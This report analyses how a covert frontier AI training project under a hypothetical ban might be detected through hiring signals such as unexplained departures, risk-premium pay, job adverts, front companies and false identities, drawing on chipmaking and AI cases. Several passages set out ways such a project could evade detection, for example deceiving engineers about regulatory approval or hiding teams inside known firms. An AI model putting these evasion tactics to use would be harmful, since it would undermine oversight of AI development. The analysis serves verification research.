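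Prometheus made little effort to hide. When Lichtenberg described Bajaj's LinkedIn profile, it listed the company and his position, although Bajaj may have added these only after the story broke. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Bajaj had left his previous company only "recently", so for some of the time before the story broke, he may not have had a departure to explain.

This case roughly tests the invented numbers above. If one person in five accepted, 100 hires would mean 400 refusals. If each person who refused had a 2 per cent chance of telling a journalist, the chance that none did would be about 3 in 10,000, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong for a company like this. Far more people may have accepted, since Bezos can offer a great deal of money and a famous name, and some staff came with the purchase of General Agents. Or people may have talked to journalists who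 saw no story in another AI start-up.

A ban on frontier training would give people a much better reason to report a job offer. Nobody who turned down Prometheus had a legal or moral duty to tell anyone, and a journalist who heard about it learned only that a rich man was starting a company. Prometheus shows that a hundred people can join an AI company without much public notice when such companies are legal and common, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen under a ban.

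### How often people leave anyway

The leading laboratories do not appear to publish turnover rates, so normal turnover is hard to measure. Keenable tried to measure it in *Thinking Machines supplied the largest researcher corridor* (2026), which lists 25 reported moves by named researchers between January 2025 and August 2026. Ten were to OpenAI, including six from Thinking Machines Lab. Software compiled the list from public web pages and Keenable did not check it, so the details may be wrong.

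Even a perfect list of this kind would miss most departures. If 10 per cent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies left each year (an invented rate), more than 800 people would have left over those 20 months. The 25 on Keenable's list would be about 3 per cent of them. The others would have left without press coverage, and hardly any would have been trying to hide.

People also often leave in groups. Axios reports that several researchers whom Meta had spent heavily to recruit soon left, some for OpenAI. The Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, and Keenable lists two of his Google DeepMind colleagues as making the same move that month. Their destination is public and the moves have an obvious explanation, even though three people leaving one laboratory for the same rival would look like a pattern to an analyst.

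People who join a stealth start-up have a lawful reason not to say where they are going. A founder may not want rivals to know what she is building, or may still be negotiating with investors. Her first employees will then be just as vague, and if they used to work together, several people from one team may go quiet at the same time. This silence usually ends when the company needs customers, announces its funding or begins to recruit openly, but Prometheus had billions of dollars and could put off all three.

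Garden leave, paid time off during which a departing employee may not join a rival, is another innocent reason for silence. An engineer on garden leave has no new employer to name and probably publishes nothing, so to an outsider she looks like someone who has joined a secret project. Her old employer can tell the difference, at least until the leave ends, because it is still paying her. The length of the leave depends on the contract, but A123 asked the court to stop its former engineers from competing for a year, and an analyst might reasonably wait about that long before treating a silence as odd.

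### Which departures would be unusual

One engineer who leaves without naming a new employer is very weak evidence of a covert project. Several such departures are more suspicious when the engineers have skills needed only for large training runs and the ordinary reasons for their silence no longer apply.

Suppose a cluster engineer, a specialist in distributed-training software and someone known for tracing numerical faults leave three different companies within a few months. Most start-ups build on models that somebody else has trained, so they wouldn't need all three. A company that wanted all three would probably be planning to train a large model of its own. It might still be a lawful stealth start-up, but fewer of those train large models than build on existing ones, and somebody in the industry would probably know who was paying for the chips.

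If none of the three has a known employer after 18 months, garden leave is an unlikely explanation and an ordinary start-up is becoming less likely. Founders of stealth start-ups still see their friends and talk about their investors, so it would be much stranger if the three engineers had also stopped answering messages, or had all moved to the same town in a place where few AI engineers live.

A report from someone who refused an offer could make such a pattern stand out much sooner. If an engineer says that an unnamed company wanted her to run a very large cluster, and a month later another cluster engineer leaves a rival laboratory without saying where he is going, an analyst has a reason to connect the two events, though neither would mean much alone. The tip about Apple's car likewise gave a reason to connect the battery engineers' moves.

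A training run may take only a few months, so an authority that waited through 18 months of silence to rule out garden leave might find that the project had already trained its model. Evidence from colleagues and former employers arrives much earlier. A123 sued within weeks of losing the last four engineers, when an outsider checking their profiles would have concluded that most of them still worked there.

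## What pay offers and job advertisements reveal

An engineer who turns down a strange job offer will probably remember the pay, even if the recruiter said little else. If it was far above the market rate, she has reason to wonder who made the offer. But AI companies now pay so much that even a very large offer may not surprise her.

### What lawful employers pay

The best-known offers came from Meta, which began hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025. That June, Altman said Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", some with signing bonuses of $100 million (quoted in Ma). Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times figure of $250 million over four years for the researcher Matt Deitke. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking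 Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch had not accepted by early August.

Meta disputes many of these figures. It rejected the one for Tulloch, and when Wired reported packages worth up to $300 million over four years, its spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, by the Chinese commentator 宁明亮 (2026), compares three accounts of the $100 million bonuses. Altman said Meta was offering them, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed it. Stone denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure was the sum of several kinds of payment. All three had an interest in the answer, since Altman and Mann were competing with Meta for staff, and Meta would not want future recruits to expect $100 million.

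Ordinary employees earn much less than this, but their pay is still very high. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Wilkins in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's cost per employee at over $100,000 a month, or more than $1.2 million a year.

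Pay in China is lower except at the very top. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* that an ordinary algorithm researcher at a large company earns 2 to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $300,000 to $440,000). A headhunter told the site that each big company has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan, and a few earning over 100 million.

Staff are therefore a large part of the cost of a frontier model. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* puts labour at about 29 to 49 per cent of frontier laboratories' total costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives the same range, but only for the share of research and development staff, including their equity, in the cost of developing four models, the newest of which was Gemini Ultra. Without equity the range was 21 to 33 per cent, and the researchers warned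 against applying it to later models.

Anthropic's accounts offer a rough check on more recent costs. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, computing and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, leaving 42 per cent for everything else. The figures for the first half of 2026 in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* leave about 47 per cent. Labour's recorded share must have been smaller in both periods, but Anthropic had not yet counted the cost of its restricted stock units, a promise of shares that most employees earn over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic also spends heavily on serving customers, which a covert project might not do, so the older estimate may be the better guide to a project that only trains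 a model.

### How an offer becomes known

Meta's attempt to hire from Thinking Machines Lab shows that people who refuse an offer can make it public. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) relays Wired's report that several employees were offered between $200 million and more than $1 billion, and that none accepted. Stone, speaking for Meta, replied that the company had approached only a handful of people, with one sizeable offer, and that "the details are off". The sums remained in dispute, but Meta admitted making offers, and for someone looking for a secret project, that matters much more than the exact amounts.

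An employer can also learn of a rival's offer from its own staff. Altman presumably knew about Meta's offers because people at OpenAI had told him, and an employee who wants a rise has a good reason to mention a rival's offer. An engineer who knew that an offer was illegal would be unlikely to show it to her manager, but one who believed the cover story might.

Recruiters and financial advisers see offers to many people, so they can notice an unusual one more easily than any single candidate can. Both already talk to journalists about their clients in general terms. Tara Shulman, who advises newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even very successful engineers often ask her what would happen if their good fortune ended. An engineer with a sudden, unexplained income would need similar advice, and her adviser would probably have to ask where the money came from.

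Recruiters may also know most of the candidates. The headhunter York told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. A recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said the company's list of targets in 2024 had a few hundred names. If several companies keep such lists, their recruiters may soon hear that someone else is approaching the same people. Colleagues also find out about pay. The report describes a dinner at which researchers guessed that a former colleague had got a 50 per cent rise by changing jobs, then learned that his pay had tripled to 3 million yuan.

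An American company that wants to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must file a statement of the salary with the government, and the law makes that statement public. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*, Business Insider used these filings in 2025 to find base pay at OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, and found that Thinking Machines Lab was paying four technical employees $450,000 to $500,000 each. A covert project inside the United States could avoid these filings by hiring only citizens and permanent residents, but it would have fewer people to choose from.

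Tax and bank records cover far more people, but normally only officials and banks can see them. These records might show that an engineer who used to work on large clusters now receives a high salary from a company with no products or customers. Investigators would first need to know which engineer or company to look at, unless a bank had reported the payments.

### Why a covert employer has to pay more

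A covert employer has to compensate its engineers for the risk of punishment. Suppose an engineer could earn w in a lawful job. In the secret job she would earn P, but there is a chance q that the authorities catch her, in which case she loses her pay and suffers a penalty worth F to her. The penalty includes any fine, the years she might spend in prison and the career she would lose afterwards. If she cares only about the average outcome, she will accept when

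(1 − q)P − qF ≥ w,

which means that her pay must be at least

P = (w + qF)/(1 − q).

With invented values of $2 million for w, 10 per cent for q and $20 million for F, the answer is about $4.4 million, or 2.2 times her lawful pay. Other invented values give very different answers for the same engineer:

| Chance that she is caught | Penalty worth $5 million | Penalty worth $20 million | Penalty worth $100 million |
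|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.4 million | $3.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 10% | $2.8 million | $4.4 million | $13.3 million |
| 30% | $5.0 million | $11.4 million | $45.7 million |

Better enforcement therefore makes the offer more noticeable. If engineers believe the authorities catch 30 per cent of offenders rather than 10 per cent, the project has to offer $11.4 million instead of $4.4 million, and more of the people who hear about the offer will wonder why it is so high.

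Real engineers would probably want more than the formula suggests, because most people dislike risk and many would refuse to risk prison at any price. The formula also assumes that an engineer who is caught loses all her pay. If the project paid her in advance and she could hide the money, $4 million would be enough, but she might then leave or talk. Holding the pay back until the end costs the project another $400,000 or so and gives her a reason to keep quiet.

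The pay an engineer will accept depends on the risk she believes she is taking. If a recruiter convinces her that the job is lawful, she sees no risk and will accept ordinary pay. Lying to her is therefore cheaper than paying a premium, as long as she doesn't work out what she is building.

Even the full premium would probably not stop a sponsor who can afford thousands of chips. If a lawful project would spend 29 to 49 per cent of its budget on staff, a covert version that had to pay every member of staff 2.2 times as much would cost roughly 35 to 60 per cent more in total.

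### Where a high offer would stand out

An offer of $4.4 million a year would attract little attention in San Francisco today. It is about three times what OpenAI's average employee received in stock alone, and a small fraction of the roughly $60 million a year reported for Deitke. Companies also negotiate new packages often. 宁明亮 cites a count by People in AI of 778 research scientists who joined Meta in one year and 785 who left. A recruiter who heard of another multimillion-dollar offer would probably assume it came from one of the usual companies.

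The form of the payment might be more suspicious than the amount. AI companies provide much of their pay in stock, which is valuable because investors will buy it or the company may go public. A covert project cannot sell shares openly, so it would have to pay mainly in cash. Finance.ua's *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic* reports Business Insider's analysis of Anthropic's visa filings for 2026, in which the two highest base salaries were $1.38 million and $1.12 million. A cash salary of $4.4 million would be more than three times the higher figure. The project could claim the money came from a share sale, but a careful bank might ask which company's shares were sold and who bought them.

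The same risk premium would be much more conspicuous where lawful pay is lower. If an engineer could lawfully earn $400,000, near the top of the ordinary Chinese range, and q and F stay at 10 per cent and $20 million, the formula gives about $2.7 million, nearly seven times her lawful pay. F might also be smaller for her, since she has less income to lose. A star who could earn $50 million elsewhere would need only $57.8 million, or 16 per cent more.

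A ban on frontier training would probably also make covert offers stand out more to the engineers who receive them. AI engineers earn so much partly because rich companies are competing to train the best models. If governments stopped that competition, lawful pay for the same skills would probably fall. If it fell from $2 million to $500,000, a covert project would need to offer only $2.8 million instead of $4.4 million, but this would be more than five times the going rate instead of about twice. The current market may therefore be a poor guide to how well a project could hide its pay under a ban.

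### When money matters less

Some people would accept less than the formula suggests because they want the project to succeed. Suppose an engineer values taking part at b million dollars a year, whether or not the authorities catch her. The pay she needs is then (w + qF − b)/(1 − q). With the first set of invented values, b = 2 halves the required pay to $2.2 million, and b = 4 reduces it to zero. An engineer who thought her country would lose a war without the model might well value taking part that highly.

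Top researchers might also accept less pay in exchange for computing power and technical freedom. According to Observer's *Meta Didn’t Win Top A.I. Talent With Cash Alone* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, says that most of his recruits already had good financial prospects where they were. Wang has an obvious reason to say this, but the refusals at Thinking Machines Lab also suggest that researchers care about more than money. A covert project with enough chips could offer computing power too, but not public credit, and an ambitious researcher might want to be paid for giving that up.

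A state can also change the other terms of the formula. If it promises not to prosecute its own engineers, q is close to zero and they need no risk premium, although they might still face arrest abroad. Coercion lowers w, because an engineer who cannot refuse the job or leave the country has no lawful alternative to compare it with. Pay is therefore likely to be a weak sign of a state project that uses its own citizens, and a better sign of a private project or a state project that needs people from abroad. But even a state may use money. A secretive Chinese project to build a more advanced chipmaking machine reportedly offered signing bonuses.

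### What a job advertisement gives away

Job advertisements are public, while pay offers reach only the people recruiters approach. In August 2024, OpenAI was advertising for a "GPU Kernels Engineer", who would write the small programs that run directly on AI chips. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, OpenAI wanted someone with a deep understanding of GPUs "or other AI accelerator architectures" and experience building compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip. The Council cited the advertisement as evidence that hardware experts often help build AI models. An analyst might also have guessed that OpenAI was interested in chips other than GPUs. But the Council quotes nothing from the advertisement about how many chips OpenAI had or where they were.

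A careless advertisement could disclose much more. An unknown company might, for example, want an engineer who has run training jobs on 8,000 H100s to work on site near a small town. Applicants might need a security clearance and knowledge of the software that assigns work on a particular kind of cluster. An investigator could use the chip type to decide which purchases to look for, and the location to decide where to point a satellite. The number of chips is especially interesting because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 8,000 H100s would be slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. The clearance suggests government work, and an address or telephone number might match another company's.

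Each of these details could mislead her. Employers often ask for more experience than the job needs, so the 8,000 chips may describe a previous employer's cluster. The clearance may be for an ordinary defence contract, and the telephone number may belong to a recruitment agency with hundreds of clients. Several advertisements from the same company would be more useful than one. If the company first advertised for electricians, then for network engineers and finally for people to clean training text, she could guess what it was building and how far it had got.

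### Two Shanghai companies at one address

In July 2026, Reuters used recruitment records to support a report that Aishengna, a little-known state-owned firm in Shanghai, was leading the production of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. The news site The Information had reported the day before that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making the machines, but did not identify it. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, named Aishengna based on one anonymous source, who also said the firm had taken in teams from two other organisations, including Yuliangsheng, a start-up that had begun testing a similar machine in 2025.

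The records supported part of this account. Aishengna had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations, but company records gave its founding date, its two state shareholders and its registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Corporate and recruitment records listed Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address in Shanghai, as one would expect if the start-up's team had moved into the new company.

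The address would have proved much less without the source, because companies share buildings for many reasons and neither the address nor the capital shows what Aishengna makes. Someone who already knew about Yuliangsheng could still have found an excellent lead by searching for other companies at its address and noticing one with a billion dollars in capital and no website. But Aishengna dates from August 2023, almost three years before Reuters named it, and Potkin does not say when the shared address first appeared in the records.

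Aishengna drew little attention to itself, but it had registered under its own name, and there is no sign that it was trying to deceive inspectors. A covert training project that expected people to check company registers could rent a separate office for very little money.

### Watching the job boards

Job advertisements could be part of a wider monitoring system, though this is only a rough idea so far. Software would collect them from job boards and compare them with company registers, shipping records, building permits and requests for electricity connections. Banks look for money laundering in a similar way, by combining signs that mean little separately. An advertisement for a cluster engineer might deserve attention if the company was only three months old and had just requested enough electricity to run a small data centre.

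The software would have to filter out many ordinary jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers found that the number of American job listings that included AI skills rose by 257 per cent between 2015 and 2023, compared with 52 per cent for all listings. The AI listings covered jobs in robotics and autonomous driving, so a useful search would need much narrower terms, such as experience with thousands of chips. Even then, it would mostly find well-known AI companies, cloud providers, lawful stealth start-ups, and recruitment agencies that do not name their clients.

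Some invented numbers show how little such a search might achieve by itself. Suppose that 500 advertisements a month ask for experience with very large clusters, and 450 of them come from companies that investigators already know. They have to check the other 50 every month, or 600 a year. Suppose also that a covert project has a 30 per cent chance of advertising for such a person, that half of these advertisements are plain enough for the software to pick out, and that investigators then recognise the project half the time. The chance of finding it is

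0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075,

or 7.5 per cent, at the cost of 600 mostly pointless checks a year. This might still be worthwhile, because reading advertisements is cheap and breaks nobody's privacy.

A careful project could reduce even this small chance. It has little need to advertise for its most experienced engineers, since recruiters can find them through referrals and published lists of contributors. Any advertisements it does place can be vague without seeming odd. Many AI companies call almost everyone a "member of technical staff", and Finance.ua notes that the title leaves the duties of Anthropic's two best-paid visa applicants unknown. The project could also claim that its cluster is for something lawful, such as weather forecasting, which needs some of the same skills.

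A secret project might find it harder to avoid advertising for the people who run its data centre. In a 2023 survey cited by the Council, 71 per cent of data-centre managers said they were concerned about finding qualified staff. Advertisements for technicians would show where a site was, but thousands of lawful data centres need the same kinds of staff.

Job boards would probably be most useful after a tip. An investigator who already had a name, an address or a town could search old advertisements for it, much as Reuters checked its source's account. The project could delete its advertisements, so it would be sensible for an authority to archive job boards long before it suspected anyone.

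A project might even advertise jobs it doesn't intend to fill. According to 华尔街见闻, technical details leak from Chinese AI companies most often through job interviews, because some candidates explain to a rival how their own team works. A covert project could interview experienced engineers, ask how they had solved its current problem, and reject them all. This would add no one to its payroll, but every rejected candidate would be another possible witness.

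## Hiring through front companies, false names and existing employers

A candidate can report only what she knows, so a covert project might hide from her who is really hiring. It might also hide its recruits once they have joined, or rely on people who never change jobs. Most of the known examples come from chipmaking, where experience is also scarce. These examples are biased because they exclude employers who hid successfully.

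### A secret laboratory in Shenzhen

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. But according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers have built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They finished it in early 2025, and by December it was producing EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

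Most of this account comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, though other unnamed sources confirmed parts of it. Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei, the electronics company that reportedly coordinates the work, responded to requests for comment.

The project needed people from ASML because no other company had mastered the technology, and the two sources thought copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Recruiters particularly wanted Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, since they still had the knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints. Retirement also explains why an engineer has left, and few people ask retirees whether they have a new job. Frontier AI is too young a field to have many retirees. The nearest equivalent might be an engineer who has sold her shares and tells friends she is taking a couple of years off.

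In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip specialists working abroad. It offered signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home, according to government policy documents. Reuters does not report what any member of the Shenzhen team received, but an engineer who came home with a large bonus would have looked like many others who had returned to work for companies that hired openly.

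One veteran of ASML was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised other former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and his employers told him to call these colleagues by their aliases at work. A second source confirmed that recruits received false identity cards. A false name can keep an engineer's real one off staff lists and, if the state cooperates, out of official records, but old colleagues can still recognise him. Anyone who recognised several people in the laboratory could later name them all to a journalist or a foreign intelligence service. AI engineers would be at least as likely to recognise one another, since so many have worked at the same few companies.

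The project's managers told recruits that nobody outside could know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei kept its semiconductor teams apart, so each knew little about the others' work. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from ASML's machines while a camera filmed each desk. These graduates had probably never worked for ASML, so nobody there would have noticed their absence.

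Some evidence remained public. Two ASML employees said that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, had joined a research institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan for lithography researchers with doctorates. One of Reuters' sources said this institute did the optical work that made the prototype operational.

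All of this was consistent with China's declared aim of making its own advanced chips. An analyst could have inferred that China was working hard on EUV machines, but not that a prototype existed. In April 2025, when the prototype was apparently already running, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine, because ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. If he knew about the Shenzhen prototype, he didn't say so publicly. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and ASML would have found it much harder to notice a retired engineer moving to China than A123 did to notice losing a whole team.

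The prototype became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters. Public records support what they said about recruiting and research, much as company records supported the anonymous source on Aishengna. But the evidence for the false names and the laboratory itself depends on people whose identities and motives readers cannot check.

Reuters published its report most of a year after the engineers finished the prototype and about six years after the recruiting drive began. A frontier training run would have been over by then. The delay mattered less for a chipmaking machine, because the government's target for working chips was 2028 and Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

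Western governments may have known more than they said. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports one China watcher's view that the prototype was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The authorities failed to keep the technology in, but they may still have noticed the recruitment, because a government can know that a retired engineer has taken a job abroad and have no legal way to stop him.

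### Disguised chip companies in Taiwan

The Shenzhen project sometimes used intermediary companies to hide who was buying its parts, and Chinese chip companies have allegedly used them in Taiwan to hide who is hiring. Taiwan bars Chinese investment in some parts of the chip industry, including chip design, and Chinese companies need approval to operate there. A company that wants Taiwanese engineers but cannot get approval therefore has a strong reason to disguise its office.

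In March 2025, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau accused SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of setting up a subsidiary that posed as a Samoan company, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. The subsidiary operated in Hsinchu county, next to the island's main chipmaking centre. *Prosecutors probe China talent poaching* (Liao, Weng and Pan, 2026) describes similar later cases in which Chinese firms registered shell companies in third countries. Other Chinese firms posed as Taiwanese. Some worked through staffing agencies, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*, so candidates dealt with a recruiter who had a local name and many ordinary clients.

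The bureau has announced large groups of raids nearly every year. Taipei Times (2022) and Taipei Times (2025) give figures for two of these groups. Reuters' *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* and *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent* cover two more.

| Announced | Companies | Places searched | People questioned | Source |
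|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 10 | not given | more than 70 | Taipei Times |
| August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 | Taipei Times |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 | Reuters |
| August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 | Reuters |

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports 166 investigations and at least 36 convictions since 2020. These figures don't give a success rate, because some investigations are still open and one case can produce several convictions. No court had convicted any of the 17 companies named in August 2026 when The Next Web described the raids. Beijing calls such hiring a normal flow of talent. Nobody can say how many disguised companies the bureau has missed.

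The press accounts describe what investigators did once they suspected a company, but include little about what first made them suspicious. One investigation does seem to lead to others. According to Liao and colleagues, investigators identified further companies during the March 2026 operation, including the electronics manufacturer Huaqin. Searches and interviews could easily lead from one company to another if both used the same recruiter or had approached the same engineers. The first clue might equally have come from a rejected candidate, a local employer who was losing staff, or a bank, but that is a guess.

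A front company also has to stay in contact with its parent, which must send money to pay the staff and gains little unless it receives their work. heise's *Taiwan* describes managers who allegedly shared chip development research results regularly with a Chinese parent company. Investigators who seize an office's computers can look for such messages. A covert training project could hire a few engineers through a front company and then move them elsewhere, but a front that employed them for months would keep producing evidence.

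Taiwanese prosecutors also have a legal advantage, because they can bring a case by showing that an office is secretly Chinese or has no permit, without establishing what its engineers were designing. In most countries a start-up can legally hide its investors, and proving that a disguised AI company was training a forbidden model would be much harder than proving who owned it.

Even with this advantage, the work takes many people. The bureau used 330 agents in the August 2026 operation, or about 19 for each company. It could search these offices only because they were in Taiwan, and it could not search a laboratory in Shenzhen, even one that employs many Taiwanese engineers.

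### Secret work inside a known company

An established AI developer could avoid recruiting by moving its own staff to secret work. Huawei reportedly did something similar for its chip programme. Reuters reports that it sent employees to offices, factories and research centres across China, where semiconductor teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week, and teams with more sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. Few people at Huawei knew how large the effort was.

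These employees still worked for Huawei, so none of them had to resign or explain a new employer. Their families must have noticed that they were away all week, but it was enough to say, truthfully, that the company had sent them to another site.

An AI company could disrupt its employees' lives much less, because engineers can run a cluster from another city. Engineers assigned to a secret training run could keep their desks, salaries and public profiles. If the company published contributor lists, their names might be missing from the next one, but ten missing names would be hard to notice among several hundred.

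The remaining evidence would be inside the company. A large training run uses chips that other teams want, and those teams will ask where the chips have gone. Managers notice when they lose good engineers to a project that nobody will describe. But such questions are common in lawful AI companies too, because they all keep unreleased models secret from most of their staff.

Keeping the teams apart, as Huawei did, would probably work less well in AI because, as Luan said, people who train a model together have to talk constantly. The company could hide the whole team from everyone else, but the team's members would know they were training a very large model.

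The engineers might not know that the run was illegal. Their managers could tell them that the regulator had approved it, or record it in the company's systems as part of a permitted project. Unless the engineers could check the approval themselves, they would have no reason to report anything, and only the few people who knew the approval was false would have a secret to keep. This route would leave less for an outsider to see than any other discussed here.

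### Linwei Ding's two jobs

An engineer can also keep a job at one company while secretly working for another. The best-documented example in AI is Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he became involved with two Chinese start-ups while he worked there, without telling Google about either.

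In August 2020, Ding began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China, according to The Wire China's reporting on his trial. The recruiter later put him in touch with six companies. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience with GPUs. Another company worried that Google's systems were so specific to Google that its engineers might not adapt to working elsewhere. This concern supports Shawn Wang's remark that some cluster expertise is specific to one installation.

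In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800, or less than $180,000 a year), plus a bonus and shares. The pay would not have made anyone who heard about the offer suspicious. The recruiter and several companies knew that a Google engineer was looking for work in China, but this is legal, and they had no reason to tell Google.

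Ding then spent almost five months in China, from late October 2022 to late March 2023, while still employed by Google. During that time he attended meetings with investors to raise money for Rongshu. Trial evidence showed that Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, had also asked him which "core people" he could bring to the team. An insider like Ding can therefore also recruit former colleagues, who would hear about the job from a friend rather than a stranger.

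By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large AI clusters. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, and named a Google vice-president as a referee. Prosecutors say that Ding had set up the email account he gave for the vice-president, and that he downloaded voice-changing software the day before MiraclePlus was due to call.

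He hid his absence from Google more simply. When he was in China again that December, an intern scanned his badge at his office building in California on at least three days while his laptop was connecting from China. Google had an automatic alert for this kind of mismatch, but according to The Wire China the company failed to flag it. The intern told the court that colleagues often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring staff to come to the office, so a suspicious record can have an ordinary explanation, even at a company that records much of what its employees do.

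Google came close to finding out in early December. Its security staff noticed that Ding had copied 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff wondered whether he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. When an investigator called him by video, it was one in the morning in China and Ding appeared in a dark room. He denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case.

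About three weeks later somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. The informant's identity isn't publicly known. Ding had spoken under his own name in front of a slide claiming that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. (The claim was part of a sales pitch, and even Luan's lowest estimate was far higher.)

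Google suspended his access within about an hour. It searched his network activity history and found that he had been copying confidential files since May 2022, about 19 months earlier. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. The FBI searched his house the day before the flight.

Google's own records already contained the evidence. But its systems captured about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity every day, and Ding had copied documents in a way that removed the details Google's software checked for. Once the informant named him, the search was quick. A government that watched thousands of engineers for signs of secret second jobs would face the same difficulty, with much poorer records than Google's.

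Ding was careless in a way that a covert training project would try to avoid. If he had not spoken at the conference, Google might have treated his resignation as an ordinary one. His case is therefore better evidence of how long a second job can stay hidden than of how likely it is to be discovered. The business involved, Zhisuan, was also very small, with two full-time employees and one part-time employee. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone.

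They also failed to link him firmly to the Chinese state. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his thefts would do so. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months.

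The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies. The indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a company affiliated with MiraclePlus 7 per cent of Zhisuan, but The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested.

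Investigators in this case had the suspect's devices, his messages and his employer's cooperation, but a judge still found that they had not proved who he was working for in the sense the law required. An analyst who has only a few odd departures and a strange job offer would find it much harder to identify who was behind them.

A covert project might also need much less of an engineer's time than Zhisuan needed of Ding's. If its own staff could handle the cluster's routine operation, it might want an expert only when a rare fault stopped the training run and they couldn't find the cause. An engineer at a leading laboratory could advise it in the evenings without travelling or copying any files. There would still be messages and payments, but hardly anyone would have a reason to look for them.

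### Identities, travel and protection

A company can print a made-up name on an office badge, and a criminal group can buy forged papers, but a state can issue a genuine identity card in a false name and make its records match, so a bank or landlord who checks the card finds nothing wrong. A state can also make exceptions to its own rules. China officially prohibits dual citizenship, but two people familiar with its recruiting told Reuters that some naturalised citizens of other countries had received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones.

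States lose much of this advantage abroad. Many of the nine Chinese companies that Taiwan began investigating in July 2023 were receiving money from China's state investment fund, its national academy or a chip conglomerate, according to Taipei Times (2023). But that money did not let them issue Taiwanese identity papers, so Chinese companies in Taiwan have had to rely on shell companies and staffing agencies, which any private business could also use.

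A state can also stop engineers from leaving the country. A company can keep its employees on site during the week, as Huawei reportedly did, but in most places it cannot take away their passports or stop them from resigning. A criminal group could hold people only by threats or force, which would give each of them a strong reason to escape and talk.

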